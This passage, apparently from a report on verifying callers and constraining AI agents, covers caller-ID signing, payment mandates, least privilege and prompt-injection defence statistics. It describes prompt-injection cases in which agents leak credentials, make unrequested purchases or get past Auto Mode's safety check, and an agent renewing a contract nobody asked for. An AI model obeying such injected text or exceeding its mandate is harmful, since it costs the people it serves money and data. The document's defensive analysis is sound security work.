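The calling side supplies the number shown on a phone's display, and for decades phone networks passed it on without checking it. Supplying a false number is called caller-ID spoofing, and it is not always fraud. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, gives the example of a business that shows its main number instead of the line it is calling from.

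STIR/SHAKEN, the American call-signing system, makes a phone company accountable for the caller's number. To sign calls, the company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved issuers. It signs a short record with a private key, and the receiving company checks the signature with the matching public key. The record includes a rating of A, B or C, called the attestation level, which depends on three conditions.

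| Level | Did the signing company put the call on the network? | Does it know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | Often not, as with calls from abroad | No | No |

Even a correct A attestation confirms only the number. The person speaking could be the customer's teenager, a colleague on a shared line or a thief with the customer's phone. The signature also contains nothing about the request, because the phone company signs the call before the caller makes the request.

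The most recent figures on unsigned calls come from companies that sell call-authentication services, not from the FCC. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* (2026) reports that 48.8% of calls were still signed on arrival, the highest share in 20 months. According to TNS (2026), about 85% of the traffic between the seven largest American carriers is signed, compared with about 20% for the others. Older networks are a major cause of unsigned calls. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains that a call can start with a valid signature and lose it because one network along the way cannot carry it. The FCC has proposed giving such networks two years to upgrade or adopt a substitute.

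Wrong signatures are a more serious problem for a system that would rely on them. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had simply accepted its customer's claim to be allowed to use the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls had an A.

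Some of these companies are dishonest, but the technical standard also lets each phone company decide what counts as a right to use a number. A company may know little about the real caller, who may have got the number from a different provider or bought service through a chain of resellers. In May 2026 the FCC proposed allowing an A only if the signing company assigned the number itself or the caller holds a certificate that traces back to whoever controls the number.

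Enforcement has been uneven. STI-GA, the industry body that governs the system, reported in its *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) that many phone companies lost or gained the right to sign calls in 2025 after FCC orders. But the FCC knows of no case of STI-GA suspending or removing a certificate issuer, and FCC staff have heard that some issuers serve a disproportionate share of the companies that sign calls wrongly.

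An automated phone line therefore can't treat a signature as a login. Rejecting every call without an A would probably turn away more than half of its honest callers. These could include some deaf callers, whose relay services worry that their calls will get a C. The line would also let in much of the fraud if it accepted every call with an A. The level is still useful as a warning sign, for example to decide which callers need a further check.

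### Calling back

In a call-back, the company ends the call and dials the number it has on file for that person, so the incoming number doesn't matter. A spoofer can make a call appear to come from a customer's phone but normally can't answer a call to it. At Clorox, a call to the employee's registered phone would probably have reached the employee, who could have said they hadn't asked for a new password. The method works on any network and doesn't depend on recognising anyone's voice. An automated line can also call the customer back and ask them to press a key to confirm.

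The call-back number has to come from the company's own records, because a fraudulent email about a new bank account will often include a phone number for questions. An attacker who can change the number on file will receive the call-back, so changing it should require at least as strong a check as making a payment. Thieves also sometimes take over a number by persuading the phone company to move it to a new SIM card. The method fails, too, for a customer who is calling because they have lost their phone.

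### A shared key in the sound of the call

*CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) puts proof of identity into the audio of the call, so that older networks cannot strip it out. The two sides, such as a bank and its customer, agree on a secret key in advance. During the call, software at each end hides data in the speech through small changes to the sound, a technique called watermarking.

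The caller's software first sends a short signal that it wants to authenticate. The receiver's software replies with a challenge made of two random-looking numbers, N and S, which it generates for this call only. The caller's software combines them with the secret key K and returns

R = first 128 bits of HMAC(K, N ‖ S),

where ‖ means that one number follows the other and HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can practically compute without the key. The receiver does the same calculation. If the results match, it sends a final signal that the caller has passed. A recording of an earlier call is useless because the challenge has changed, and even a perfect imitation of the customer's voice fails without the key.

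The hidden channel carries only 25 bits a second, or one bit in each 40 milliseconds of speech. The challenge and the response are 128 bits each, but error correction expands each message to 511 bits, which takes about 20 seconds to send. The whole exchange took 63 seconds on average. That is tolerable in a conversation with a bank clerk, but slow for an automated assistant. A line that used CallShield would have to delay any consequential action until the exchange finished.

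With clear audio, 86% of attempts succeeded the first time. When the software could retry up to twice with a stronger watermark, the success rate rose above 99%. Under the harshest filtering in the retry test, retries raised it from 62% to 95%. Rabhi and colleagues used recordings of American phone conversations and simulated the noise, echo and delay, so performance on a real mobile network could be worse. No attacker without the key got through, which depends more on the cryptography than on the sound quality.

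CallShield proves that a device holding the key is on the line, but not who is using the device. It also can't verify a caller who has never exchanged a key with the company.

### Verified accounts and signed media

A verified account is the closest thing on a social network to a signed call, but the meaning of its badge varies by network and has changed over time. Twitter used to give the badge to well-known people and organisations after checking who they were, then began selling it to subscribers in November 2022. Within days, someone bought one for an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly and used the account to announce that insulin was free.

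Even a careful check confirms only who owns an account, not who wrote a particular post. The AP's account had a verification badge when hackers used it to report explosions at the White House. Grok's account was also genuine when it posted the payment order.

Content credentials attach the proof to a file instead of an account. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator adds a signed record of how it made or changed the file. The record includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, so a file altered later no longer matches its record.

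A valid credential can show that a certain camera took a picture and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't rule out a staged scene or a wrong caption. For example, someone could use an old photograph of a fire in one city to illustrate a false report about another. Missing credentials prove very little, because many websites remove them from uploaded files and most files never had any.

Signing would have helped in the AP case if the agency had stored its signing key separately from its Twitter password. The hackers could have posted the false report but not signed it, and a trading program that required a signature would have ignored it. The same program would still act on a false report that the agency signed in good faith.

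### A mandate for an agent

A system that receives a command from an AI agent needs to know who authorized it and what they allowed, as well as which agent sent it. The person the agent works for can sign a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do, which the agent presents with its command. A useful mandate names the person, the agent and the permitted action, and sets a limit and an expiry time. The command also needs a one-time number, and the receiver refuses any number it has already accepted. This prevents replay, in which someone copies a valid command and submits it again.

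The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies this kind of verification to shopping. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, though that doesn't show how many purchases now use AP2. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assigns further work on the standard to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its login standards.

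AP2 uses separate mandates for the purchase and the payment. The shop checks the purchase mandate, and the buyer's wallet provider and card network check the payment mandate. If the buyer is present, they approve the exact purchase. If they are away, they sign an open mandate that contains only limits, such as a maximum price and a list of shops. The agent later signs a closed mandate for one specific purchase and presents it with the open one. A buyer can therefore ask the agent, for example, to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100.

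AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assume that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so the design treats every agent as a possible attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore requires the screen where the buyer approves a mandate to be ordinary software with no language model behind it. Otherwise, an agent compromised by prompt injection could show the buyer one thing and have them sign another. The protocol also requires ordinary code to carry out every check on a mandate, even at a shop that uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

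The agent is identified by a cryptographic key pair. The open mandate contains the public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the private key. The protocol does not assess whether the agent is trustworthy, and leaves shops to decide which agents to deal with.

Somebody also has to vouch for the buyer's signature. AP2's *Agent Authorization* lets an outside issuer, such as a bank, do this by giving the buyer a digital credential. The buyer can then authorise many different agents, and shops need to trust only the issuer. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can collect the buyer's approval and sign the mandate itself. This is simpler, but every shop then has to trust every such company to keep its agent from accessing the signing key.

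The shop also signs its offer. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which describes how a related shopping protocol carries these documents, requires the agent's side to sign the shop's complete offer, including the shop's signature. Neither side can later change the price or the goods without invalidating a signature, and both can use the signed documents as evidence in a dispute.

Maloyan and Namiot's single-use approvals are narrower than AP2 open mandates. Each approval contains a hash covering both one action and the identifiers of everything that influenced it. An open mandate lets the agent make a range of purchases, so the buyer doesn't have to be available at the time of sale, but an attacker can try to steer the agent within that range.

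### A £200 order under a £150 mandate

Suppose Nadia asks her AI assistant to buy walking boots from a particular shop for no more than £150. Her phone shows these limits, and she approves them with her fingerprint. The resulting open mandate expires in an hour, like the sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate*. While comparing boots, the assistant reads a review that calls everything under £180 unsafe, and it orders a pair for £200. The shop signs the offer, and the assistant signs a closed payment mandate for £200. The wallet provider then checks the order.

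| Check | What the wallet provider finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's approval | A trusted key signed the open mandate | Pass |
| The agent | The key named in the open mandate signed the order | Pass |
| The match between documents | The order refers to this open mandate and this offer | Pass |
| Expiry | 20 minutes have passed out of 60 | Pass |
| One-time number | The provider has not seen it before | Pass |
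| Payee | The shop is on Nadia's list | Pass |
| Amount | £200 is more than £150 | Fail |

The provider refuses and returns a signed receipt with an error. The shop never gets a payment credential, so it cannot take payment. The assistant can still show Nadia the £200 boots and ask her to approve that exact purchase.

A system that checked only signatures would have paid, because both signatures are valid. Nadia did authorise this assistant, and the assistant did place this order. The signatures show who approved the mandate and who sent the order, but the provider must compare the two amounts to learn whether the mandate covers the order. The operating system at Tymshare had a similar flaw in how it handled the compiler.

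The shop might not have caught the problem either. It checks the mandate for the goods, which may list the acceptable boots and shops, but the spending limit is in the payment mandate. AP2 shows each party only the limits it needs, partly so that a shop doesn't find out how much a customer is willing to spend. Each party therefore has to do its own checks rather than rely on another's.

Small errors in the code could also undo the limit. AP2 defines amounts in the smallest unit of a currency, so £150 should appear as 15000. But one example of a limit in the specification is 100.50, which looks like dollars and cents. If one program writes the mandate in pence and another reads it in pounds, Nadia's limit becomes £15,000.

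### What the agent can still do

If the review had led the assistant to buy a bad pair of boots for £149, the purchase would have passed every check. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on AP2, warns that injected text can bias which product an agent chooses. AP2's designers accept this risk and rely on the limits to cap the loss.

The assistant might also spend the money twice. The one-time number stops anyone from submitting the same order again, but the assistant could sign two different orders for £140 under one open mandate. AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second order until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. Wallet providers and card networks may reject overlapping orders but don't have to, so the protection depends mainly on the agent's side, which the design otherwise treats as a possible attacker. The documentation suggests letting ordinary code hold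 the agent's key and inspect each order before signing it. For repeat purchases, a buyer can also set a total budget, but then someone has to keep a running total.

AP2 doesn't yet cover an agent passing its mandate to another agent. Any scheme that allowed this would have to limit the second agent to the authority the first had, and let a shop trace the order back to the buyer.

Proof of authority works best between parties that already know each other, such as a bank and its customer or a company and its regular suppliers. New customers have no key, and people who have lost their phones can no longer use theirs. Companies still have to serve these people, so they offer another way to get access, as Meta did with its recovery tool. An attacker who can't forge a signature will claim to have lost the phone and use that route instead.

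## The case for limiting the action and asking a person first

A customer who has lost their phone sounds just like an attacker who pretends to have lost one. Some engineers assume that a few such attackers will always get through, however well a company trains its models, restricts its forms, labels its data or verifies its senders. They would decide how much harm a deceived system may do, then remove its ability to do more.

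Even OpenAI, the main advocate of training, gives companies similar advice. Its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the worst it can do before someone or something else has to make a decision. An invoice agent with full use of the company's bank account could empty it, while one that can only prepare payments for an employee to release could at worst produce a bad draft.

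### Limits on what the agent can do

The oldest of these controls is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) held that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, describes what can happen without this limit. A company lets an agent that installs security patches write to any file on its machines. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the agent could write only to the files that patches change, the second request would fail however the insider worded it.

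An agent can also use a password without having it. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company, one of which had 12 API keys (passwords that programs use with each other) in a settings file. In Maiti's design, a separate program holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send any request that program allows, but cannot steal the keys.

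Least privilege doesn't help much when the job itself is dangerous. An agent that handles invoices has to be able to pay them, so the company needs to limit each payment.

A list of approved recipients lets the agent send money only to accounts that the company has already checked. Anyone who can add to the list can get money sent anywhere, so the agent must not be able to edit it. Maiti applies the same idea to network traffic by letting each type of agent contact only a few named sites, such as GitHub for research agents. But an agent can still leak secrets through an approved site's public pages. NetworkTigers' *7 cases where AI agents acted on input nobody verified* describes a test that a list allowing GitHub would not have stopped. Researchers hid instructions in a public bug report on GitHub, and the agent that processed it published secret credentials in the same report.

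A spending cap limits the size of one payment or the total over a period, and a rate limit restricts how many payments the agent can make in an hour. A cap on single payments is nearly useless by itself because an attacker can make more payments. Suppose an attacker takes control of the invoice agent at 5 p.m. on Friday and an employee notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. The company adds the controls below one at a time.

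| Control added | Most that can have left the account by Monday at 9 a.m. |
|---|---|
| At most £2,000 per payment | No limit except the balance |
| At most 5 payments an hour | £640,000 |
| At most £10,000 per calendar day | £40,000 |
| A 48-hour wait before money leaves | £20,000 |
| Approved recipients only | £20,000, all of it to existing suppliers |

Without the daily total, the largest possible loss is

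c × r × (t − d),

where c is the cap on one payment, r is the number of payments per hour, t is the number of hours before someone notices and d is the length of the wait. If the wait is longer than t, an employee can cancel everything.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. Meta took 44 days to discover the Instagram breach, so a two-day wait on password resets would have achieved little unless the system had also warned the owner at the address on file. Cancelling an action can also be difficult. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent may leave valid credentials with another service, and that withdrawing the credentials may not stop work already under way, so the company has to be able to do both.

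Attackers can also exploit limits. Someone who can trigger many small payments could use up the daily limit and delay payments to real suppliers.

Another option is to replace a final action with one that people can undo. The agent could move a file to a holding folder instead of deleting it, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. Some actions have no reversible version. Once an outsider has read a customer's medical history, for example, the company can't undo the disclosure. Cryptocurrency transfers are almost as hard to undo, and the tokens from Grok's wallet came back only because the recipient returned them.

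For actions that remain dangerous, the system can ask a person to confirm on a second channel that the sender of the original message does not control. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended something similar for computers in general, a lock that needs two keys, which different people can hold, so that deceiving one person is not enough. In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026) of Google propose deciding permission separately for each action on each piece of data. Most actions would proceed uninterrupted, but a risky one would trigger a challenge, such as touching a physical security key or getting a manager's approval. In one of their examples, a system administrator looks up basic facts that any experienced colleague would know, then attempts a rapid series of operations, which the system stops until the administrator touches the key.

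The request for a person's approval has to go through a second channel, outside the conversation that an attacker may be influencing. NetworkTigers describes an experiment by Unit 42, a security research group, in which a user asked a financial assistant only for research. The assistant consulted another company's research agent, and hidden instructions from that agent made the assistant buy 10 shares. A confirmation request on the user's phone would have revealed the purchase before it happened.

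### What an approval request should show

Touching a security key proves that someone is present, but not that they understand what they are approving. Wiz, a security company, found related flaws in six AI coding assistants in its GhostApproval study, which NetworkTigers summarises. A file that seemed to belong to a project could be a link to a sensitive system file, such as the list of keys that can log in to the computer. Some assistants showed the user the project file's harmless name while changing the system file, and others made the change before asking.

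OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, and not just the name of a familiar service. The source of the request matters as well, particularly when different parts of it came from different people. For the invoice with a new bank account, the difference might look like this:

| | Poor request | Useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Allow the agent to use the payments tool? | Pay £4,200 to the account ending 7731 |
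| Source | Not shown | An employee asked for the payment, but the account number came from an email that arrived today |
| Effect | Not shown | This would be the first payment to this account. The supplier's usual account ends 2095. Nobody can cancel the payment after 6 p.m. |

An employee who sees the useful version of the request has a reason to call the supplier. As in AP2, ordinary software should produce the request, and the approval should cover only the action shown. Here, the software should work from the actual payment order and the company's records.

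The request also has to state consequences that the amount doesn't make obvious. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract. If the request showed only the payee and the price, it would look like an ordinary bill to the person reviewing it.

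The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, never the agent, because an attacker who had fooled the agent could persuade it that no approval was necessary. They suggest letting several agents approve actions of moderate importance and adding a person for the most serious ones. The agents' agreement is weak evidence that an action is safe if they have all read the same deceptive email. But asking a person about every action is also unreliable, because people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

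### Powers that are dangerous together

Some powers are fairly safe separately but dangerous in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three by hiding an instruction in the untrusted content to send out the private data. If the agent lacks any one of them, the theft fails, even if the model obeys every injected command it reads.

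An email assistant can easily have all three parts of the trifecta. It can read messages from strangers, search the inbox for password reset links, and forward them. Removing the outside connection is harder than it looks, because an agent can hide stolen information in the address of an image it loads or a link it shows the user. Willison notes that people often create this combination by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers, each of which seemed safe alone. He dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since he considers that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security, and tells users who combine tools to avoid the trifecta entirely.

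The trifecta concerns stolen data. It doesn't cover an agent that has no secrets but can spend money or delete files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's idea, extends it to such actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
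- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check must supervise them. The reasoning is that a serious attack has to get from A through B to C, so removing any one of them stops it.

Meta describes several ways to limit an email assistant. To keep out untrusted input, the assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends. To keep it away from private data, it could run in a test environment with no real data. To limit what it sends, it could write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent can also change its configuration partway through a task. For example, it might search the web first and then permanently lose its outside connections before opening internal systems.

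Each choice has a different drawback. The first assistant is no use for mail from new customers, and the second is useful mainly for training. The third can read everything, but somebody has to check its messages to new people. The rule's main practical value is probably that a developer can see these drawbacks before building anything.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. One that reads strangers' posts and publishes replies, but has no access to private data or sensitive systems, can spread a false accusation. One that reads messages only from trusted senders can receive a malicious message from a friend's hacked account. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user clicks through a warning. It also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to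 approve their actions. Meta is studying whether other AI systems could supervise those agents, but safety would then depend again on a model recognising an attack.

Meta's own account recovery tool, launched about five months after the rule, seems to have had all three properties, and it responded too quickly for a person to have approved each request. The tool's comparison of email addresses could have served as the reliable check, but it failed. Companies that use the rule to identify where a check is needed still have to make sure the check works.

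### Limits on stock orders

Stock markets already have mandatory limits on automated actions. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5. The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through that access (SEC, *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*, 2010).

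Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker needs controls designed to reject an order before it enters the market if the order

- would take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit fixed in advance,
- has a price or size outside set bounds, alone or together with other orders over a short period, or
- appears to duplicate another order.

Only people and accounts that a broker has approved may use its trading systems, and its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

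The financial limits apply whatever prompted the order, so the broker's software doesn't have to determine the cause. Suppose a customer has a limit of $20 million and its trading program tries to buy $50 million of shares. The software rejects the order whether the program was following a sound strategy, acting on a typing mistake or reacting to a post from a hacked news account. The rule doesn't specify the limits, so the protection depends on each broker choosing sensible ones.

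The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer whose program has gone wrong can't raise its own limit. A broker may, by written contract, let a customer that is itself a registered broker handle certain regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, and the first broker remains responsible. A broker must review all its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. On Bankr, by contrast, a stranger could widen the powers of Grok's wallet by sending it a token.

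The rule was already in force when the false AP report appeared in April 2013, and prices fell anyway. This could happen without the controls failing, because they limit what each broker and customer can lose, and many firms can sell at once without exceeding their limits. A company that caps its own agent has the same problem if thousands of other companies' agents react to the same false message.

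### When AI output may reach machinery

In industry, a bad command can injure people or damage equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies address this risk in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a dam or a water treatment plant. Unlike the SEC's rule, the guidance is voluntary.

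The agencies' guidance doesn't ban AI from controlling machines. Some controllers already run small predictive models, for instance to balance loads or spot faults. The agencies are much warier of language models, which they mostly expect to find in business systems that use data exported from the plant. Because such models can produce plausible but false information, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

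How AI output should reach equipment depends on whether the AI is passive or active. A passive system only makes recommendations, such as servicing a generator before it breaks down. It can read the plant's data but not change anything, and engineers put its advice through their existing process for approving changes. An active system influences the controls directly. The agencies urge caution with active systems because a problem can grow before operators notice it, and they advise limiting active control without a person involved. If an AI does update the control logic, the system should use safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to create points where a person can intervene. The plant also needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

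People remain responsible for physical safety, and the agencies want them to have evidence that does not come from the AI. They suggest training staff to compare its output with vibration, temperature and voltage readings and with their own senses. An engineer who can hear that a generator is running smoothly can more easily reject bad advice than a clerk who has only the agent's summary. The agencies also worry that staff who rely on AI will lose the skills they need to run the plant without it.

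The guidance also favours one-way connections, in which the plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no permanent route back in. An injected command in a business system then has no direct path to a pump or valve, although it could still lead to a bad recommendation that an engineer accepts.

A broker can enforce its limits automatically because rejecting an order is usually safe, but stopping a machine may not be. The agencies warn that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary shutdowns or safety incidents, so a plant can't simply halt whenever something looks suspicious. This is one reason to involve operators who know the equipment.

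### Leaving a channel unconnected

The strongest form of this argument is that some public channels should never be connected to consequential actions. For example, a bot that moves money when it reads a reply on a social network has little benefit, since its owner could make the same payment in an app. The risk is large because anyone with an account can keep trying to trigger a payment. Every filter, label and signature check on that channel has to work each time, but none of them are needed to keep the money safe if the bot can't make payments.

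Official advice on agents is nearly as strict. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. In August 2026 the Directorate (2026) gave individuals much the same advice and recommended that a person review and approve what their agents do. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the invoice agent.

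A company can also reconnect a channel without realising it. One agent might write a daily report on public complaints, and another might use that report to issue refunds. Neither agent takes orders directly from the public, but a stranger's complaint can still lead to a payment. To keep the channel disconnected, the company has to trace where text from it goes, so it still needs labels showing where text came from.

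The main objection is that some services exist to act on strangers' requests. Someone who calls an ambulance may be using a borrowed phone and have no way to prove who they are, and a delay could kill the patient. Customer service is less urgent, but it also has to help new customers and people who can't log in.

Supporters of strict limits can answer by comparing the harm from obeying a false request with the harm from refusing a real one. An ambulance service should accept unverified calls because a false one usually wastes a crew's time, while refusing a real one could be fatal. A bank can block a card when a stranger reports it lost, since the owner can have it unblocked, but it shouldn't send a replacement to a new address on the same evidence. Even protective actions need limits, because somebody could repeatedly block an enemy's card, and a hoax call that brings armed police to a person's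 home can be dangerous.

A channel that is allowed to trigger one action shouldn't be able to trigger others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an AI customer support agent that looks up account details. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses. Because the system checks permissions only when it starts, the attacker can use the agent's sensitive account functions, then reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request and separating the agents would limit the damage without closing the support line.

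A company can take strangers' calls and still ignore payment orders in public replies, because a customer whose post gets no response can phone or log in instead. Someone who has lost both their phone and their password has fewer options. The company can offer them a slow account recovery, where it sends a warning to the old address and waits a few days, or a fast one that thieves will also try.

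## Can a model learn to reject every injected command?

A company whose model refused every injected command could do without many of the limits, labels and approval requests described so far. Attack success rates have fallen a long way since 2025, and some developers now report a rate of zero on particular tests. The strength of that evidence depends on who made the attacks and how many times they could try.

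### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests are misleading, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attacks had succeeded close to 0% of the time. The team's adaptive attacks, which took the defence into account, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

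Three of the defences added wording to the model's prompt, three trained the model on examples of attacks, four were filters, and two used a hidden test that an injected command was supposed to disturb. One of the prompt defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with known attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The most resistant filter still let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

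These attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing an invoice agent would lack. Nasr and colleagues gave them plenty of computing power and, in some experiments, access to the model's internals or to a filter's confidence scores. The researchers defend this as normal practice in security, where a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. Secrecy seems to help only a little. One of the hidden tests failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time against one who knew everything about it.

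Human attackers did even better than automated ones. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every task in a selected subset, while an automated search broke 69% of those tasks.

The study is strong evidence against trusting a test that uses only old attacks, but weaker evidence about what training can achieve. Nasr and colleagues note that image-recognition models gained real resistance only when developers generated new attacks during training, and only to the kinds of attack used. The three trained defences in the study relied on attacks prepared in advance. OpenAI's training method, in which an attacker model keeps adapting to the model it faces, came out in March 2026, five months after the study.

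### Attack success rates in 2026

A success rate can mean either the share of single attempts that work or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works.

A model can resist almost every attempt to inject a command and still fail in many scenarios. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make an agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

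Contestants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, the secrecy requirement lowers the rates. The most resistant models carried out the harmful action about 1% to 3% of the time, but often revealed it in their reply.

Most newer figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Anthropic's figures on repeated attempts are unusually detailed. The table below uses Anthropic's own account of its browser tests and its system card figures, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder. OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Sol comes from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The last row is from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that anyone can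 download.

| Model | Test | Attack success | Earlier model on the same test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Using a browser, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0%, or 1.4% with added safeguards | Sonnet 4: 13.8%, or 2.0% with the same safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 (57.1% with safeguards) | – | VentureBeat |
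| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Programming, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Using a browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | – | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | About 2.9% | – | Cross |
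| Beam, November 2026 | Simulated office, travel and banking tasks, one fixed attack | 3.1%, or 0.3% with a warning in the prompt | – | Reflection AI |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the results depend so much on the test. Opus 4.5 has a rate of 8.0% here but had 0.5% in the contest. Within a single test, though, the trend is clearly downward, including outside Anthropic. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Progress is not perfectly even. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark but fell between two earlier models on safety tests for programming and computer use.

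Downloadable models vary much more. Reflection AI ran the same fixed attack on 11 of them, and it worked 0% of the time on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 43% on Inkling 1T. A short warning in the prompt cut Inkling's rate to about 1% with almost no loss of useful work. But Nasr and colleagues overturned results of this kind, and Reflection AI says its figures don't cover attackers who adapt. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which does adapt, had up to 200 attempts per scenario against Beam. Single attempts rarely worked, but the attacker could still succeed in most scenarios.

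### How much a zero proves

In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". The figures support him, but zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios don't mean that the true success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, with a true rate of 2.3% there would be no successes about one time in 20. But attackers don't choose at random; they look for cases that the testers missed.

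Another reported attack success rate of zero was overturned within weeks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an Auto Mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, then built an attack specifically for Auto Mode that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time. His sample was too small to establish the exact rate, but it is clearly above zero.

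Rehberger's attack also contained no instruction to do anything harmful. The model chose steps that ran his code while it carried out an ordinary request. A model that rejected every injected command could still be vulnerable to this attack. Kim and colleagues therefore list malicious data, such as a harmful software package, separately from prompt injection.

Sometimes the failure is in the software around the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's browser assistant, which started certain tasks when the user clicked but didn't check that the click was real. Another program in the browser could fake a click and have the assistant read the user's email. As with Meta's missing address check, training the model better would not have helped.

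Successful attacks on the newest models seem to be getting rarer. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks against leading models from every provider, but says it is the only known benchmark with any against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its claim also suggests that Google's model is hard to attack.

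### One success in many attempts

Even a filter that misses only 1% of attacks gives weak protection when an attacker can keep trying, as in the earlier example of a public reply feed. More generally, if each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

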